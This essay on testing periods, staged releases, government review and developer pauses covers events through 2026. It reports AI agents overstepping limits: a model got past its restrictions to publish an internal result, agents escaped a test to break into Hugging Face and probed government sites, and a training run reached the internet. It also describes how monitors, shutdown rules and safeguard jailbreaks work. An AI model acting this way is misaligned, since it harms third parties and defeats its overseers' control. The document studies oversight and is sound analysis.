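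Testing early checkpoints is useful even when they differ from the final model. OpenAI says more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o, and that it used the weaknesses they found in earlier checkpoints to design tests for later ones.

The best reply is that evaluators can test a model throughout its training, which gives them more time without delaying the launch. Rolling submissions did the same for vaccine regulators. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggests testing when a model in training overtakes the best existing ones, and again after major changes to a released model. Early access also lets evaluators examine a model before the developer's staff use it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the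 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the incident happened much earlier in development.

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later the company announced that outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). By November it had signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called them credible partners but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. The simplest check would be for evaluators to publish, without needing approval, when they first got access to each version and what they could do with it.

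Developers add that no test period, however long, will find everything. OpenAI reported that during limited internal use, one of its models, built to work alone for very long periods, behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. It concluded that a developer must also monitor its models and be able to pause them or return to an earlier version. METR agrees that testing before release is not enough by itself. But monitoring works best for harm that a company can stop in time, and withdrawing a model is too late once someone has learned from it how to make a virus.

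### Late reports and a bypassed safety board

Outsiders can check few of these claims if the safety report appears after the launch. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Its outside experts kept testing the model until late June, METR published its results on August 7, and OpenAI published its full safety report the next day. In 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also came about three weeks after the model's release. Google described that release as experimental, although anyone could use the model.

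Developers often finish testing before release and write up the results afterwards, so a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. A few weeks' delay may do little harm if the model is safe. But customers have to decide whether to use the model without the evidence, and the company can no longer respond to criticism by postponing the launch. METR published its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day each model came out, which shows that long delays are avoidable. Even in those cases, outsiders first saw the evidence too late to object before the launch.

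A developer can also skip the review. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of their most capable models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. Keach Hagey gave a similar account in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman, and added that OpenAI's directors learned about the missing approval only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

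The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) urged both companies to do more laboratory testing before releasing their products to the public. A small trial in one country can still be a sensible way to find faults that a laboratory would miss. But Microsoft apparently went ahead in India without waiting for the board approval it needed, so a longer review period would have made no difference.

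## Staged release and government review, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.6

A developer that won't give testers more time before a launch can still limit how many people get access at first. In a staged release, it gives access to larger and larger groups, deciding between stages whether to expand further. OpenAI made the method famous in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used it for models that could find and exploit software flaws, and by June the US government had some influence over when the next stage began.

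### How stages divide the decision

A company that releases a model to everyone on one day has to decide everything beforehand, when it knows least about how people will use the model. In a staged release, the company first decides only whether to give a small group access, and what it learns from that group can change its next decision. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct leads to much the same plan.

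Suppose a model has a fault that harms one user in 10,000, and its developer releases it to 1,000 people, then 50,000, then 10 million. There is about a 10 percent chance that the fault harms anyone in the first group. It will almost certainly harm someone in the second group, where about five cases are expected. If the developer notices and stops there, it prevents about 1,000 cases in the third group.

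This works only if somebody notices the five cases, the developer is willing to stop, and the early users resemble the later ones. Early users rarely resemble the people who would misuse a model, because a developer picks first customers it trusts. These customers can show how often a safeguard interferes with honest work, but they won't try to use the model for crime. To learn about misuse, the developer has to pay experts to attack the model or watch what criminals do after the wider release.

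In a staged release, a developer can't take back the weights once it publishes them, and it may not control when they become public. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, and OpenAI feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. OpenAI trained four versions and at first published only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5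 billion, in November. It adopted the term "staged release" only in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did during those nine months. Its staff monitored websites and forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They studied bias in the model's output and tested whether software could recognise text the model had written. Four universities and institutes agreed to study the larger versions before the public could use them.

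One of these partners, a team at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. On a ten-point scale, the stories scored 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model. This is the clearest case of a finding influencing the next decision. But the Cornell team made the finding by studying the full model before its release, and OpenAI could have arranged that study without publishing the smaller versions.

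Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but OpenAI had said in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. If a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, a detector that classified 95 percent of each kind correctly would catch 95 of the machine's articles but also flag 495 that people wrote, so about five in six alarms would be false.

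OpenAI released the full model anyway, mostly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People on the forums had talked about misusing GPT-2, which OpenAI attributed to media coverage of its own announcement, but they showed little technical skill, and the talk had died down by May. The company admitted that it couldn't observe governments and skilled criminals, the people best able to misuse the model, so its failure to find misuse is weaker evidence than it sounds.

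Many researchers thought the staged release was a bid for attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it a publicity stunt. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, machine-learning researchers also objected because they couldn't verify OpenAI's results, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved. OpenAI did get publicity, but it already had that in February and didn't need nine months of research to keep it. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had staged the release of a similar model, praised OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", which seems about right.

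A more serious objection was that OpenAI couldn't hold the model back for long. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model as a recent graduate of Brown University, argued that the delay slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Another researcher, Connor Leahy, had planned to publish his own version against OpenAI's wishes, but changed his mind after talking with the company and others. Some critics also thought early exposure to the model would protect people. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay asking the company to publish everything, compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which fools fewer people now that everyone knows about it.

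By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its plan partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release, so the last stage was more practice than precaution. The practice was useful, and it carried little risk because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. But OpenAI never set a rule for when to stop the release. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan, but it didn't specify how bad either would have to be.

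### Mythos Preview and a head start for defenders

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it held back Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, previously unknown to the developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

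Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted the partners to fix their software before attackers had a similar tool, whereas OpenAI had used the time between its GPT-2 releases mostly to find out whether the model was dangerous. Willison, an outside developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

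In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on June 2, 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to 12 months. That would end the defenders' head start whether or not they had finished. By the time of publication, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but people could not check, report and repair flaws as fast as the model found them. Because a flaw is open to attack until it is fixed, the number of repairs would be a better measure of what the head start achieved than the number of flaws found.

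Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the roughly 200 participants would be one in a thousand. Those left out still benefited. For example, a small hospital is safer when Microsoft repairs the software it uses. But they couldn't use the model to check their own software.

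Anthropic alone decided when to move to the next stage. It required new safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less dangerous model. There was no deadline, so the default was to wait. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built good enough safeguards. A week later it released a model of the same class to the public and called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The work may well have been nearly finished, since the company had doubled the staff working on it in the month before the launch. But it hadn't published a test the safeguards had to pass, so outsiders couldn't tell what had changed in that week.

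### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary process for reviewing models before release.

A developer would ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using classified tests of the model's skill at cyberattacks. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

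The order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, though many summaries describe it as a 30-day review. A developer that gave the government one day would still be following the order. The period ends when the first partners get the model, so officials would have longer before a public release if the partners used it for a few weeks first. A draft had allowed up to 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued this would slow releases. The full 30 days is still about 21 business days, twice what METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

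If officials haven't finished after 30 days, the order doesn't keep the developer from going ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the process could miss risks if large developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. The order doesn't define a covered model. There is a fair reason to classify the tests, since a developer could train its model to do well on published ones, but outsiders then can't check whether the NSA treats every company alike.

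The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. This doesn't take away powers that agencies already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Fable 5, withdrawn after three days

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners. Everyone else could use Fable 5, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Requests they flagged went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, but they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

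Anthropic staged the release by ability as well as by customer. The public got most of the model's abilities immediately and waited only for those Anthropic considered dangerous. Biologists lost the most because Fable 5 sent most of their questions to the older model, even when the questions were harmless.

Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards through a bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults. They found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in what Anthropic described as a brief initial testing window. A longer window might have shown whether the institute could complete the jailbreak.

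At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The ban took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

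Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, and several of them found the same flaws. All the models it tried could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

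If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic obviously wanted to show this, but anyone with Amazon's report could easily test the claim by trying the same prompts on the other models.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks training a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, tried both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the ban on June 30, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

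The government also gained a larger role in later releases. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to let officials test its most capable models and their safeguards before broad release. Fortune (2026) interpreted this promise as an attempt to avoid another such delay. These commitments are formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them after the government had taken its best product off the market.

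Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear procedures and a technical basis. It objected to withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow jailbreak. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a convincing criticism of the threshold, but it doesn't show that the government should have ignored Amazon's report.

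The company proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would score low on added capability if weaker models could do the same work. If officials adopted such a scale and published the score at which they would act, developers would know the stop rule before launch.

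### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

On June 24, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) traced the request to conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. She called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand.

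The preview began on June 26. It included about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. OpenAI said the procedure was to send names to the government and receive feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The company planned to add more customers the following week.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest version, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers during testing but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI put it below its Critical level. The company had also already spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated attempts to break the safeguards. During the preview, it wanted human experts to keep attacking the model and customers to report when the safeguards blocked normal work. Twenty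 approved customers could help find those blocks but would reveal little about how criminals might behave.

CAISI ran its own tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) reported the launch on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

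A source told reporters that the government had given OpenAI the green light, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The official was probably right about the law, since the government had made a request and the executive order created no licensing requirement. But OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order, because it had just watched a rival lose its best model overnight.

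| Federal action | Criteria | Who decides | Time limit | If reviewers don't finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of skill at cyberattacks | The NSA director decides which models are covered; the developer decides on release | Up to 30 days before release to partners | The developer can go ahead |
| Fable 5 ban | A reported jailbreak, with no published threshold | Commerce Department | None | The ban stays |
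| GPT-5.6 preview | None published | Officials approve customers; OpenAI formally decides on wider release | None published | Access stays limited, if OpenAI keeps cooperating |

The voluntary process has a time limit and lets the launch go ahead by default. In the two cases where officials held up a model, they had no time limit and the default was to wait. This spared CAISI the kind of deadline that makes approvals bunch together at the FDA, but the companies and their customers did not know how long they would have to wait. Both delays lasted less than three weeks.

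### The European and Californian rules

The European Union and California wrote their rules down in advance. Neither requires a government to approve a model before release.

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign it as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which has placed binding duties on them since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach those duties since August 2, 2026. The Act also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so Europe has a statutory version of the power that the Commerce Department improvised.

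The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, but this is guidance rather than a minimum waiting period. A company that signs must decide that a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and must send the EU's AI Office a report by the day of release. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version. The AI Office may therefore have no time for review before the release.

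The deadlines are shorter once something has gone wrong. After learning that its model may have been involved, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health, rights, property or the environment. These first reports can be incomplete, which is sensible because a company that had to finish its investigation first would report too late for anyone else to respond.

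California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue of more than $500 million, must publish their safety procedures and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law sets no testing period. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

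A company could test a model for three days and still meet every deadline in both sets of rules, although it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office. Even so, either set of rules would have given Anthropic a public text to compare the government's actions with, which it did not have in June.

### Secrecy and favouritism

In Fortune, Roytburg and Nolan quote the view of Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Other critics pointed out that companies had no way to appeal, and that officials could use secret criteria to favour one company over another.

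No one quoted there showed that officials had favoured anybody, and both leading American developers had a model delayed in the same month. But because the criteria were unpublished, favouritism would be hard to prove even if it happened. The government was also choosing which of OpenAI's customers got GPT-5.6 early, and a bank or software company that got it two weeks early could gain an advantage over its competitors.

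The best defence of the officials is that they had to act before the rules existed. When Amazon's report reached the government, the agencies still had weeks to finish the framework, and waiting for it would have meant ignoring a possible danger in a model already on sale. Their action fits the shift of power to the executive that Scheuerman described, and it would be harder to excuse if it became routine. Amodei's proposed legislation would replace such action with a permanent process.

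Private companies can favour some organisations over others too. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, and organisations it left out could not appeal either. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Testers could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would drop them from the next release. A board would need staff and someone to appoint its members, but it would fit the GPT-5.6 preview well, because neither OpenAI nor the White House would choose the customers. Anthropic took a smaller step in October 2026, when it opened a programme through which security teams could apply for three levels of access.

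### Defenders who have to wait

OpenAI objected to the preview mainly because it kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. The company accepted the arrangement for a few weeks but didn't want it to become the "long-term default".

The harm from delaying a release depends on how much better the new model is than the ones defenders already have. Defenders could still use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 during the 13-day preview. Anthropic had also found that defenders were struggling to repair flaws as fast as AI could find them, so another model that finds flaws would have helped less than its test scores suggest. The delay therefore probably did little harm. A six-month delay would be much harder to justify, because attackers might have an equally good model from another developer by then.

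Withdrawing a model after release does more damage than holding it back for the same length of time. Fable 5's customers had three days to start building it into their work, then lost it without warning. If the government had tested Amazon's technique on weaker models before sending the letter, it might have decided that a new classifier was enough and left Fable 5 online while Anthropic trained one.

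### What a release review can't reach

The executive order's process applies to models that a developer plans to give to outsiders. It has no rule for internal deployment, which can last months before the 30 days begin. A model that was stolen or tried to escape its developer's control during that time would be just as dangerous. The ban on Fable 5 did apply inside Anthropic, but it distinguished between employees by nationality, which has little to do with either danger.

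SB 53 partly fills this gap. Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Three months is a long time at the current pace of development, but the office at least learns about risks from unreleased models.

Open-weight models are harder to control because a government letter cannot disable a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit code, as Anthropic found, then a letter to an American company did not keep that ability from attackers.

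Because determined people will find an open model, it makes more sense to review open models earlier than to give up on reviewing models, as is sometimes suggested. A developer can run a new model as a hosted service for a few months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable. It would also have to guard the weights better than the people who had Stable Diffusion's weights did in 2022, or the review period might last only 12 days.

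## OpenAI's pauses of July to September 2026

The federal reviews of June 2026 concerned models that developers wanted to give to outsiders. Over the next three months, OpenAI repeatedly stopped earlier work, including training runs, tests and its staff's use of unreleased models, and it also cancelled a release. It made these decisions itself, partly under rules it had already written, so they show how a developer's own stop rules work when following them is expensive.

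### What OpenAI's framework required

The Preparedness Framework covers capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles that hold attackers back, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It rates a model Critical if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

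A High rating mostly restricts deployment, while a Critical rating also restricts development. In both cases, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides. But the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision.

Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating halts development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, but the 2025 text lists detailed security practices only for High models. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18, 2026, it was still planning the update, though it had a model that might already be Critical. It therefore had to work out what would be safe enough while the people building that model waited.

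The clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival's risky release could also have weakened a pause. The longer OpenAI holds a model back, the more likely a rival is to make such a release. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its main posts about the summer's pauses.

### The long-running model

On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) revealed that the company had cut off its staff's access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test it spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions, then published a result that OpenAI had told it to share only inside the company. OpenAI quickly took the posting down,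 but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long jobs. It also built a monitor that follows a whole job, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would have approved. When staff replayed a small set of the old cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

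OpenAI gave no dates for the pause, but limited access had been back for several weeks by July 20, so staff probably lost it in the spring or early summer. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and for publishing such a candid account. The pause was fairly easy to make, since no customer was waiting for the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using software) escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing any research work in which they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

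OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had been incomplete. It had concentrated on its staff's use of frontier models and on its biggest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, which fell into neither of those two categories.

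OpenAI later concluded from further testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. This is only partly reassuring, because the framework calls for measuring how dangerous a model could be by testing a version that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons. The models were therefore least restrained during tests of their most dangerous skills, and those tests needed at least as much monitoring as the public products.

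After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend the monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, while staff trained smaller models to see how they behaved.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 6, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its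 hacking ability.

OpenAI stopped some of the work because it was unsure whether Astra was below the threshold, without waiting for proof that it wasn't. At Challenger's last launch review, by contrast, the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, and they were overruled because they couldn't.

But OpenAI paused only the activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements, whereas the framework requires a halt to further development. The company could fairly reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that a complete halt would have stopped the tests needed to do so. It moved safety research to the more secure systems first so that this research could restart before other work. Still, outsiders can't check whether the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, because the framework didn't contain one.

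OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. In a post on September 1, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and said the model's safeguards were good enough for release. By then the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public had 27 days' notice that the model might be Critical, but only two days to examine the company's case that it was safe to release.

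OpenAI kept some of this caution when it released Astra. At first the model would help with defensive work such as checking code for security, but not with writing attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested Astra with tricks meant to get forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, so OpenAI also used separate filters and monitored its users.

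### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

The stop rule that OpenAI announced on August 18 works on a much shorter timescale than the framework. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity.

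If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, for example by getting into a system it was supposed to stay out of, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at the highest priority. If they can't determine conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers any use with tools.

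This default protects judgement by giving hurried people an easier question. Someone who gets an alert at three in the morning only has to decide whether they can show that nothing is wrong, not whether a suspicion justifies interrupting a colleague's run that cost millions of dollars. If they are still unsure when the half hour ends, they stop the run without having to win an argument with its owners. The deadline applies only to the decision to let the run continue. Once the activity has stopped, the teams can take as long as they need to work out what happened.

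The rule also reflects the unequal harm of the two possible mistakes. A needless pause wastes some computing and a few hours of someone's time, while a failure to pause could let a model break into another company. Suppose the monitor checks 10,000 jobs a month and ten of them involve a real breach. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags one percent of the others, about 100 of its 110 alarms will be false. Pausing after an unexplained alarm is then worthwhile if a real breach would do more than ten times as much harm as a needless pause, as an attack like the one on Hugging Face almost certainly would.

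The rule could fail if staff get used to false alarms. On the same invented figures, a person who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right ten times out of eleven. After a few weeks, tired staff might call an alert false in the 29th minute because the last ten were. Requiring staff to decide "conclusively" prevents this only if someone checks the dismissals afterwards. OpenAI could also plant a few realistic breaches, as airports do with images of weapons, and publish how many the teams caught.

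False alarms also affect customers, because OpenAI uses similar monitoring on the public version of Astra. The company warned that the system would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running jobs. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the product may ask the user to review the action, and the user can then continue. In software that connects to the model directly, the task stops. A user who wants the job finished is a much weaker reviewer than a security team, but stopping every flagged task would make the product very annoying to use.

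Monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model use it covers, though the share varies widely between jobs. If a test runs a model on 1,000 chips, OpenAI needs about 200 more to monitor it. The company won't bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That is a lot of computing for a company that competes on the size of its training runs, but monitoring lets most work continue, and a full pause would leave far more chips idle.

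The rule depends on an alarm going off, and if none does, the default is to continue. The monitors partly rely on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in it. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than earlier models.

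### The run that didn't stop

On September 20 a model in training got past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

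Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run within half an hour of the alert unless they could show that the alert was false. They paused it about two hours late. The detection worked well, so more sensitive monitors would not have helped. Under OpenAI's September training guidelines, a run pauses if nobody acknowledges an alert. That might not have helped either, because somebody acknowledged this one. A safer rule would keep the countdown going until a person stops the run or records why the alert is false.

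A drill might have revealed that the shutdown was faulty before OpenAI needed to use it. The company had given drills a lower priority in the 2025 framework, preferring to have people attack its safeguards continuously. Such attacks are a good test of whether a model can get past a restriction, but they don't necessarily test whether the shutdown works or whether the person on call knows how to use it.

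OpenAI then went further than the alarm rule required. On September 25 it disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on several federal government websites during the summer. Hours later it announced that it had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). It would resume only after confirming that it had fixed the gap and attacking the system again to look for others. It abandoned the affected model's training run and planned to start a new one.

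The company's explanation, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), shows a benefit of writing down the argument for safety in advance. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it. Since other runs presumably relied on the same restrictions, it made sense to stop them too, even though they had raised no alarm.

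The pause stopped tests as well as training, so for a time OpenAI learned less about whether its best models were safe. The pause was also a sign that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

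On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched 25 days earlier. It had planned to add the new model to ChatGPT and Codex in October. The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

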